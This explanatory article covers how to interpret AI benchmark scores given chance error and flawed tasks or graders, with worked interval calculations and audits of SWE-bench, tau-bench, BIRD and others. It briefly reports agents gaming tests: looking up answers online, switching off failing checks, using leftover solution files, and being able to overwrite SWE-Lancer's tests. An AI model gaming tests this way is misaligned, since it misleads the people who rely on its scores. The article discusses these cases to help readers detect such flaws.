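# How to read benchmark results when the benchmark has known flaws, and how to choose an AI system from them

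## What a benchmark score measures and how it can be wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for grading them, that people use to compare AI systems. A task is one question or job, such as a chemistry problem with four options, a bug to fix in a software library, or an airline customer's request to change a flight. The system can be a model alone, or a model plus the software that runs it as an agent, calling tools and reading the results over many steps until the job is done. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and that software together. The same model can therefore get quite different scores on one benchmark when it runs with different software.

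The grader decides whether the result counts as a pass. It may be a program that compares the answer with a stored key or runs a set of software tests, a second language model working from written criteria, or a person. Programs are cheap to run and give consistent results, but they tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form. The success rate is the share of tasks that the grader passes, and a leaderboard ranks systems by it. If one system has 76% and the next has 73%, the first leads by three percentage points.

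AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how press releases and company blog posts have displaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place for these comparisons, with each company picking the benchmarks it shows. Regulators and buyers use the scores too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, lists several provisions of the EU AI Act that rely on benchmarks, including the one for classifying general-purpose models as a systemic risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports.

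Buyers differ in how much weight they give a benchmark score. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers at the City of Amsterdam. Even the technical staff did not know particular benchmarks and had trouble judging the numbers. They expected raw scores to push them towards the highest-scoring model, even if others might do as well in practice and suit the city better on other grounds. The computer science researchers in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) relied first on colleagues. Five of eight chose mainly on cost, and some settled for a model that was good enough. Both studies rely on what people say about how they choose, which may differ from what they do.

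### Chance error and systematic error

Suppose a system passes 380 of 500 tasks, a success rate of 76%. Part of that figure is luck, for two reasons. First, the 500 tasks are a sample. The benchmark's makers could have written another 500 of the same kind, and the system might have passed 371 of those, or 390. Second, most systems respond differently each time. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent passes one task on 90% of attempts and another on 50%, so a second run of the whole benchmark will give a somewhat different total. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends several attempts, or trials, per task to reduce the luck that comes from varying responses. Extra trials don't reduce the luck that comes from the choice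 of tasks, because the tasks stay the same.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For results that are either pass or fail, the calculation starts from the standard deviation, which is the square root of the success rate times the failure rate:

√(0.76 × 0.24) ≈ 0.427

Dividing by the square root of the number of tasks gives the standard error:

0.427 / √500 ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

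A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. Here that is 3.7 points, so the interval around 76% runs from 72.3% to 79.7%. The 95% means that if testers drew many sets of 500 such tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. With 50 tasks instead of 500, the same 76% would have a margin of nearly 12 points.

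The "true value" of a score can mean either performance on the exact questions in the benchmark or performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates these two quantities, which are usually reported as a single percentage. The formula above suits the second quantity but gives too wide an interval for the first, because the questions are fixed and only the variation between runs adds uncertainty. Someone choosing a system will almost always want the second quantity, since their own work is not in the benchmark. Using a score this way assumes that their work resembles the benchmark's tasks, which is a generous assumption for most scores. *More than Marketing?* (2024) concluded from interviews with practitioners that most benchmarks give limited information for deployment decisions.

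A systematic error does not shrink when testers add more tasks of the same kind. If the answer key is wrong on one task in twenty, and the makers write ten times as many tasks with the same care, the key will still be wrong on about one in twenty. The confidence interval narrows, but the score is off by as much as before.

A faulty task has an error in its statement, answer key, tests or environment. Anthropic describes a typical fault found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks at the command line. The task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place. A system that saves a correct script elsewhere gets a false fail, which is a right result graded as wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also got a false fail on a flight-booking task, where it found a loophole in the airline's written policy and reached a better solution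 for the customer than the one in the answer key. A false pass is a wrong result graded as right.

A model may also do better on a benchmark than on unseen questions because its training data included the benchmark, so the International Network's guidance suggests keeping questions or answers private. NIST has a programme, reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance. An agent may raise its score even without having seen the benchmark in training. The guidance lists cases in which models searched for the answers online during the test, switched off failing checks, or came across solution files left in the test environment.

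For comparing systems, the size of a systematic error matters less than how evenly it affects them. If a broken answer key lowers every system's score by four points, the order is still right even though the scores are wrong. Grading errors that affect some systems more than others can change the order.

### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for benchmarks that test agents, based on two conditions. Task validity requires that a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity requires that a system gets a pass if and only if it has done the task. When both hold, a pass is evidence of the ability. Task validity fails if a task has a shortcut or is impossible, and outcome validity fails if the grader passes failed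 attempts or fails successful ones.

Both conditions are harder to meet in benchmarks for agents than in older multiple-choice benchmarks. The makers must supply a working environment and tools as well as a question, and the grader must judge an outcome that can take many forms, such as a block of code or an altered database, instead of just matching letters.

The checklist's best-known example is tau-bench, a customer service benchmark. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of company rules and access to a database of bookings or orders. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, and on some tasks also checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the database comparison as rigorous and deterministic. It is deterministic, in that the same final database always gets the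 same verdict. But some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the fare rules out a refund, and decline. This leaves the database unchanged, as doing nothing would, so the comparison gives both the same verdict.

Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It scored 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35%. A second trivial agent, which dumped the contents of the database into its reply, scored 40%, because the required text on a few tasks was as short as "4". On the retail tasks, the agent that did nothing scored only 6%.

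The three-point gap between 38% and 35% is small compared with the margin on the GPT-4o agent's score, which is about 13 points by the formula above because the airline set has only 50 tasks. The experiment matters because it shows that an agent can pass 19 of those tasks with no knowledge of airline rules and no ability to read a booking. This doesn't mean that every system's score is 38 points too high, since a capable agent that checks the ticket and declines has earned its pass. Also, the GPT-4o agent's 35% comes to fewer than 19 tasks, so it must have failed some that it could have passed by leaving the database alone.

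The same 50 tasks also caused some correct runs to be marked as failures. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o agent scored 39.6% on the full airline set and 49.4% after tasks with wrong answer keys were removed. Some of that rise may be because the removed tasks were harder anyway, but ten points is a lot. Finding such tasks requires reading what the agent did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), two language models read the full record of each failed run alongside the policy and the answer key. They attributed the failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably met the customer's request. This is a sensible way to find runs wrongly marked as failures, but it can't find runs wrongly marked as passes because it only examines failed runs.

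These findings date from 2025, and newer systems have long since replaced the ones tested. The flaw still mattered for a while after GPT-4o. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models through one agent program on the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 at medium effort scored 30%, below the agent that did nothing. Since then, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the makers of a successor benchmark, tau3-bench, have altered 29 of the 50 tasks.

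### The audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten agent benchmarks. They chose them mainly for popularity, from those that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion.

The item-by-item results show that missing one item is enough to put a benchmark among the seven that failed, so the failures vary widely in severity. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, fails on task validity only because its instructions do not state the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, has a much more serious flaw, since an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. Five of the ten benchmarks miss at least one item on both validity lists, and only Cybench, a set of security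 puzzles, clears both. SWE-bench, whose tests let some wrong software fixes through, fails on outcome validity alone.

The classification is also less firm than the counts suggest. The paper's introduction uses tau-bench as its example of poor task validity, yet in the detailed assessment tau-bench passes all ten task-validity items and the same flaw is counted as a grading problem. Both classifications are defensible, because the task needs no action and the grader doesn't check that the agent looked anything up. The effect on the score is the same either way, and the measured effects are more informative for a user than the counts.

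| Benchmark | What it tests | Defect | Effect that Zhu and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | freelance programming jobs | agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible with no job done |
| tau-bench, airline | customer service | doing nothing passes some tasks | 38% possible with no action |
| KernelBench | code for graphics chips | tests vary too few properties of the input | about 31 points too high |
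| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | use of a web browser | live websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |
| WebArena | jobs on websites | loose text matching, unreliable AI judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |

The first two rows give the score a trivial or cheating agent could get, which is an upper limit on the error these flaws can cause. An agent that doesn't cheat on SWE-Lancer may never touch the test files, so its score may be unaffected. The other three rows estimate how inaccurately the benchmark scored actual work.

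The reporting failures affect leaderboard readers most directly. Of the ten benchmarks, only MLE-bench came with a measure of statistical significance, so readers of the others had to work out even the chance error themselves. Nine of the ten also gave no result for a trivial agent, a check that takes almost no effort and would have exposed the tau-bench problem immediately.

Some benchmark makers have since used the checklist. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, goes through it and confirms that an agent that does nothing scores 0, because it produces no files to grade. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports how much its results vary from run to run and lists the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. In both cases the makers assessed their own work, and the 2025 audit covers neither benchmark. Zhu and colleagues caution that their findings may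 not hold for later versions of the ten benchmarks they examined.

A user choosing a system from such tables can look at the confidence interval as well as the success rate, as the checklist advises. They can also wait for someone to repair the benchmark or else drop it, pick the system with the highest score anyway, or decide by trying systems on their own work.

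## The case for reading intervals instead of success rates

Benchmark makers can't remove every flaw, and someone who needs a system this month can't wait for corrections. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask makers to disclose the flaws that remain. Under items R.7 to R.9 of the checklist, makers should describe their efforts to find and correct flaws, discuss how the remaining ones could affect the results, and estimate by how much. Item R.10 covers measures of statistical significance, such as confidence intervals, and R.11 covers guidance on interpreting the results given these flaws.

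None of the ten audited benchmarks offered the guidance that R.11 describes. Eight failed the item, and Cybench and MLE-bench passed only because the auditors found no grading flaws that called for guidance. Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote an example of good reporting for BIRD, one of the eight. The example uses "we" as if BIRD's own team had written it, but the team's actual paper failed all five items.

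BIRD tests whether a system can turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The grader runs the system's query and a reference query, then compares the outputs. One task asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, a query can reasonably return all of them or just one, but the outputs can differ, so the grader may fail a reasonable answer. Some reference queries are also wrong. Zhu and colleagues report the share as 11.65%, based on corrections by Arcwise, a group with its own entry on the leaderboard.

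The model text then advises against choosing a model by its success rate alone and suggests using the confidence interval "as a reference".

### The revised BIRD leaderboard

Zhu and colleagues recalculated BIRD's leaderboard on this basis, adding an interval and a range of possible ranks to each of its 61 entries. Six of the entries show how the ranges work:

| Published rank | Entry | Score | Interval | Possible rank |
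|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CHASE-SQL + Gemini | 74.9% | 66.8–71.4% | 1–13 |
| 4 | ExSL + granite-34b-code | 72.4% | 64.9–69.6% | 1–22 |
| 13 | OmniSQL-7B | 69.0% | 62.2–67.0% | 1–33 |
| 14 | PB-SQL + GPT-4o | 68.6% | 61.9–66.7% | 2–34 |
| 22 | MSL-SQL + DeepSeek-V2.5 | 66.8% | 60.5–65.3% | 4–36 |
| 23 | AskData + GPT-4o | 65.9% | 59.8–64.6% | 7–37 |

The intervals lie below the scores because Zhu and colleagues first adjusted each score for the faulty answer key.

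An entry's possible ranks come from counting the intervals that overlap with its own. The first entry's interval starts at 66.8%. The 13th entry's interval reaches 67.0%, so the two overlap, but the 14th entry's stops at 66.7%. Twelve other entries therefore overlap with the first, and it could rank anywhere from 1 to 13. The fourth entry's interval starts at 64.9%, and the 22nd entry is the last whose interval reaches that high. No interval lies wholly above the fourth entry's, so it could rank anywhere from 1 to 22.

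The published order looks much less informative once intervals are considered. Among the first 13 entries, only two of the twelve gaps between neighbours are larger than one point. OmniSQL appears twice, with the 32-billion-parameter version at 69.2% and the 7-billion-parameter version one place lower at 69.0%. Someone who follows the ranking would choose the larger version for its 0.2-point lead, although it needs far more computing power. The intervals give almost no evidence that it is better, so a buyer could save money by choosing the smaller one.

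A user can still use the intervals to drop most of the table with some confidence and focus on a shortlist. The first entry's interval lies entirely above those of 48 others, and plain GPT-4, at 46.4%, can rank no higher than 50th. Calculating a simple interval takes little extra work because it requires only the score and the number of tasks.

### The interval for a lead

Each interval on the BIRD leaderboard describes one system's score. A person choosing between two systems needs an interval for the difference between their scores, which has to be calculated separately.

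Suppose systems A and B attempt the same 500 tasks. A passes 380 (76%) and B passes 365 (73%), so A leads by three percentage points. Both systems pass the same 335 tasks and fail the same 90. A alone passes 45 of the remaining 75, and B alone passes the other 30.

The unpaired calculation uses just the two scores. It treats them as if they came from separate sets of tasks and combines their standard errors, which are 1.91 points for A and 1.99 for B:

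standard error of the lead = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.91² + 1.99²) ≈ 2.76 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.4 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points, where a negative lead means B is better.

A paired comparison uses the results task by task. Each task gets a difference of +1 if only A passes it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they get the same result. The average difference is 15/500, or 0.03, which is the three-point lead again. The standard deviation of the differences is

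√(75/500 − 0.03²) ≈ 0.386

and dividing by the square root of the number of tasks gives the standard error:

0.386 / √500 ≈ 0.0173, or 1.73 points

The margin is now 3.4 points, and the interval runs from about −0.4 to 6.4.

Pairing narrows the interval because the two systems tend to fail the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, and the lead changes much less than either score. The unpaired calculation includes this shared variation in the uncertainty about the lead. Without pairing, a tester would need nearly 1,300 tasks for each system, instead of 500, to get a margin of 3.4 points.

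The headline scores don't determine the paired margin. If A passed every task that B passed and 15 more, the scores would still be 76% and 73%, but the margin would be only 1.5 points and A's lead would be clear. A user who sees only the two totals can't distinguish that case from the one above, so the unpaired interval is the best they can calculate. The paired interval requires either the task-by-task results or a summary of how closely the two systems' results agree. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a public collection of tests that can calculate both intervals.

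### Miller's recommendations

These formulas are standard in other sciences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set them out for language models, at a time when most developers put the highest score in bold without giving an interval. However, Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, already published intervals, and the report on Meta's Llama 3 models included simple ones.

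Miller treats a score as an estimate for the wider population of similar questions and makes five recommendations. The first is to calculate a standard error for every score, and Miller suggests printing it beneath the score along with the number of questions. Another is to compare two models by the difference in their scores on each question. The rest cover questions that come in related groups, repeated runs, and planning how many questions a test needs.

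Miller also asks developers to publish the correlation between two models' results, which measures how far they pass and fail the same questions. A reader can then work out the paired standard error without the individual results:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

For A and B the correlation is about 0.61, and the formula gives the same 1.7 points as before.

Miller illustrates the method with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, which someone is considering for work in coding and mathematics. The example uses made-up results on real benchmarks.

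| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (Python coding) | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought scores higher than Galleon on two of the three benchmarks, and by wider margins than Galleon's lead on the third, MATH. But only Galleon's lead is statistically significant at the 5% level. This means that two equally good models would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Equivalently, the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. Miller concludes that a careful analyst would lean towards Galleon, contrary to the first impression.

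The example shows why the number of questions matters, since HumanEval's 164 can't settle a gap of three points, but its conclusion goes too far. The HumanEval interval runs from Dreadnought being 7.2 points better to Galleon being 1.0 point better, and most of it favours Dreadnought. Someone who mainly wants help with Python therefore has some reason to prefer Dreadnought, though the evidence is weak. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, warns against this step of treating a result that is not significant as showing that the difference is absent or small.

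Miller's advice has not become the norm. According to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), the dominant practice is still to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. Chandrahas reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other five gaps were significant, so the published order was more reliable than the order at the top of BIRD's leaderboard. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method from two models to any number and tries it on six models that answered the same 1,497 questions. It concludes that a claim about ranking needs both the pairing and the correction for multiple comparisons.

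### Why overlapping intervals mislead

A system's possible ranks on the revised BIRD leaderboard depend on whether its interval overlaps with those of other systems. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses the same rule to identify a top group of models that it calls statistically indistinguishable from the leader. Statisticians have criticised this rule for decades because two results' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the results is statistically significant.

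Two intervals stop overlapping when the lead exceeds the sum of their margins, which for A and B is 3.7 + 3.9 = 7.6 points. But the unpaired margin for the lead is only 5.4 points. Chance errors in two separate scores partly cancel, so the formula adds the squares of the two margins and takes the square root. If the two standard errors are equal, the intervals separate only when the lead reaches about 2.8 of its own standard errors, while a 95% interval for the lead excludes zero at 1.96.

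Ryan and Leadbetter (2002), in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means*, describe a Texas survey about bicycle helmets. About 67% of pupils in grades 4 to 6 agreed that students must wear helmets, against 42% in grades 7 and 8. The confidence intervals overlapped slightly, because the lower end of the first was 59.0% and the upper end of the second was 59.3%. Yet a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two groups held the same views.

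In *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, Armstrong and Poirier (2025) reexamined a political science experiment with 30 possible comparisons. They found that judging differences by whether confidence intervals overlapped gave the wrong answer for seven of them. With intervals at roughly the 84% level, overlap agreed with tests of the differences in all 30. Because no single level works everywhere, they recommend testing the differences first and then choosing chart intervals that agree with the results.

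The choice of rule changes the shortlist on the BIRD leaderboard. Applying the unpaired formula to the intervals that Zhu and colleagues print narrows the first entry's range of possible ranks from 1–13 to 1–7. Its lead over the seventh entry is about 3.1 points with a margin of 3.3, so chance could explain it. Its lead over the eighth is about 3.7 points, which exceeds the same margin.

The overlap rule also ignores pairing, which makes it even stricter when systems attempt the same tasks. Ryan and Leadbetter call it "exceedingly conservative" for paired data. For A and B, a lead of about 3.4 points would be enough in a paired comparison, but the overlap rule requires 7.6. If the 75 tasks on which they differ had split 48 to 27 instead of 45 to 30, A's lead would be 4.2 points, with a paired interval from 0.8 to 7.6, yet the separate intervals would still overlap by more than three points.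 Using 84% intervals wouldn't fix this, because they roughly reproduce the unpaired margin.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether systems can pick the right meaning of a word in context, compares two systems with a paired bootstrap. A program repeatedly draws a new sample from the benchmark's 4,861 items, allowing repeats, and recalculates both systems' scores on each sample. The spread of the differences between the two scores gives an interval for one system's lead over the other. The paper can therefore rank two systems even when their separate intervals overlap substantially.

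The overlap rule's one advantage is that it is stricter than a test at the 5% level. If two systems are equally good and their results are independent, their intervals will fail to overlap only about once in 180 comparisons, whereas the test would find a difference once in 20. Some extra strictness is useful because a table of 61 entries contains 1,830 pairs. But the rule is equally strict whether a user is choosing between two systems or sixty, and that strictness happens to be about right for nine comparisons.

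A user who has only a chart of separate intervals can still safely conclude that the difference between two systems is significant if their 95% intervals don't overlap. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that the difference is not significant if one system's score lies inside the other's interval. This second rule holds for independent results but can fail for paired ones. For example, B's 73% lies inside A's interval of 72.3% to 79.7%. But if A had passed every task B passed and 15 more, the paired margin of error would be 1.5 points, and A's 3-point lead would be significant.

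Most of the case for intervals still holds despite this criticism. But a user comparing two systems should look at the interval for the difference between their scores, calculated from paired task results if those are available, instead of comparing the separate intervals around each score.

### What "as a reference" leaves open

The advice has a second weakness that better statistics won't fix. Thirteen entries on the revised BIRD leaderboard could be first, and a user can usually deploy only one. The model text gives no guidance on which to choose, or on whether to collect more evidence first.

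Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are equal, so the advice doesn't by itself justify treating them as tied and choosing on price or convenience. The paired interval for A's lead, −0.4 to 6.4 points, includes zero, but it also includes a lead of six points for A and a lead of at most 0.4 points for B. A user could equally read it as a reason to choose A, which has the higher score and probably isn't worse.

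Two users can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same interval, because the choice also depends on facts outside it, such as how much money B would save and how much harm a few extra failures per hundred tasks would do. If B is much cheaper and someone checks every result anyway, B may be the better buy even if A really is three points ahead. If the prices are equal, there is little reason to pass over A.

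## The case for repairing or dropping a flawed benchmark

A confidence interval describes chance error only, so it can be narrow and still miss the true value. If a benchmark's tests reject every solution to one task in ten, a system that can do 85% of the tasks will score about 76.5%. With 500 tasks, the 95% interval runs from 72.8% to 80.2%, which excludes 85%. More tasks of the same quality wouldn't correct this error. On this view, someone has to fix the faulty tasks, remove them, or give up the benchmark.

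### OpenAI's two audits

The best-known example is SWE-bench, released in 2023. In each task, the system is given a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code to resolve it. The grader then runs tests that the system isn't shown. Some of them failed until the project's developers fixed the problem, and others are older tests that should still pass. The changed code must pass all of them.

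Some of the tests in SWE-bench rejected correct fixes, and some task statements left out requirements that the tests checked. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It picked the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they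 reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover 362 of them.

Even the minimum share of faulty tasks affects how the top scores should be read. OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. A system that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the leaders had already reached 80.9%, leaving little to gain on sound tasks. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points in total, which is slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score.

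Memorization explains at least some of this. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release history. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each reproduced the original fix or the task's exact wording in some cases.

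OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which seemed to have leaked less. It then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the results from July 2026. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises these shares as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement.

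### Which faults lower scores and which raise them

The audits found several kinds of fault, and they affect the score in different ways. The spacing example below comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, and the other examples are OpenAI's.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | the tests import a function by a name that the task never mentions | false fails |
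| Hidden requirements | the tests cover three bugs, but the task describes one | false fails |
| Misleading statement | the task asks for one space, but the test expects two | false fails |
| Tests too weak | an incomplete fix satisfies the tests | false passes |
| Leaked solution | the model remembers the original fix | correct results that don't show ability |

A leaked solution makes the score a poor guide to how the system will do on new code, even though the fix works and the pass isn't strictly false. A model that has memorized the original fix can also meet hidden requirements, which the task description doesn't state.

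False fails can't be the whole problem with SWE-Bench Pro. The leading model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but only 531 remain after subtracting the 200 that the agents judged broken. It therefore passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix, or passed because the tests were weak. The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

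### How auditors find faulty tasks

Reviews by teams of engineers are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 42.2% in safety tests.

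Those rates depend on the auditor's accuracy. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately proposed fixes for 21 faults, and the agent, running an earlier Claude model, found 14 of them. When people checked 56 of the major faults it had reported, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. This is accurate enough to produce a list for people to check, but not to delete tasks automatically. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a finding that counting a fault as detected whenever the auditor flags the task for any reason can overstate the auditor's detection rate by up to 54 percentage points.

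A cheaper method needs only the pass and fail results. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from an assumption behind most leaderboards, that a system's total score sums up its ability. If so, the results should follow the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing:

probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

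Each system has one level of ability and each question has one level of difficulty, so a more able system has a better chance on every question. Systems that pass one question should therefore tend to pass the others. The method measures how closely the results on each question correlate with the results on the rest, and flags the questions with the lowest correlations. A negative correlation means strong systems tend to fail a question that weaker ones pass. On one question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

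Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of faulty questions among those flagged, the share was 84%. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an account from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives 84% as the figure across all nine, which is too high. On GSM8K, the method helped the reviewer find 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed.

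The screening can't catch a task that every system fails, as may happen with an impossible coding task, because results that never vary can't correlate with anything. It can also flag a sound question that needs a different skill from the rest. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models and at least ten organisations, which a new or expensive benchmark is unlikely to have.

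### Repairs, audit trails and withheld data

Repairing a flawed task is often harder than finding the flaw. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training models. To prove that a test was too strict, an AI agent had to write a reasonable solution and show that the test rejected it. The usual repair was to add the missing requirement to the task statement without giving away the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs avoided giving away the solution and passed a second audit.

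SWE-Bench Pro now exists in at least three versions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 tasks, repaired some and discarded others, which left 642 of the original 731, and hardened the grader for every task. A separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so a buyer should check which version each vendor used.

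*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would state how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would add a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, but did not describe the test's contents or give results for other companies' models.

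The second score is the most useful part for a buyer because it shows whether a system's lead depends on doubtful tasks. But the size of the change between scores can be misleading. Wang and colleagues report that average performance on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9% when they left out the tasks their agent flagged. Some of that rise may only reflect the removal of hard tasks, as with the tau-bench corrections.

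OpenAI's audits fall short of Ganhotra's standard because the company published its totals without identifying the tasks it judged broken. SWE-Bench Pro V2 also flagged 200 tasks, but outsiders can't tell how much the two lists overlap.

Better tests can't fix a benchmark whose tasks have leaked, so testers need tasks that the models' developers have never seen. In NIST's programme of blind tests, an organisation with data submits a dataset and a task, AI developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme is still small. NIST's July 2026 road map describes a launch with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover quantum dots, genomics and video events, so few buyers will find their own kind of work there yet. NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

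Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret doesn't fix errors in its answer key. Epoch AI, a research group, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, nearly all of them unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June, and the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Secrecy may have let the errors go unnoticed for longer, since fewer people could check the answers. But most of the faulty problems were worth repairing, and the benchmark kept 338 of the 350.

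### Objections to repairing or dropping

Replacements have faults too. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to repair SWE-bench, then recommended SWE-Bench Pro to replace Verified, and eventually rejected both. *Veritas* (2026) ran corrupted outputs through the graders of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer benchmark, and the graders of six tasks accepted one. Switching from a benchmark with published faults may therefore only replace known errors with unknown ones.

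Supporters of repair can answer that this calls for regular maintenance, with new audits as models improve and results accumulate. Truong and colleagues ask for this too, but it may not happen. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers mostly accept the need for more reliable measurement but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

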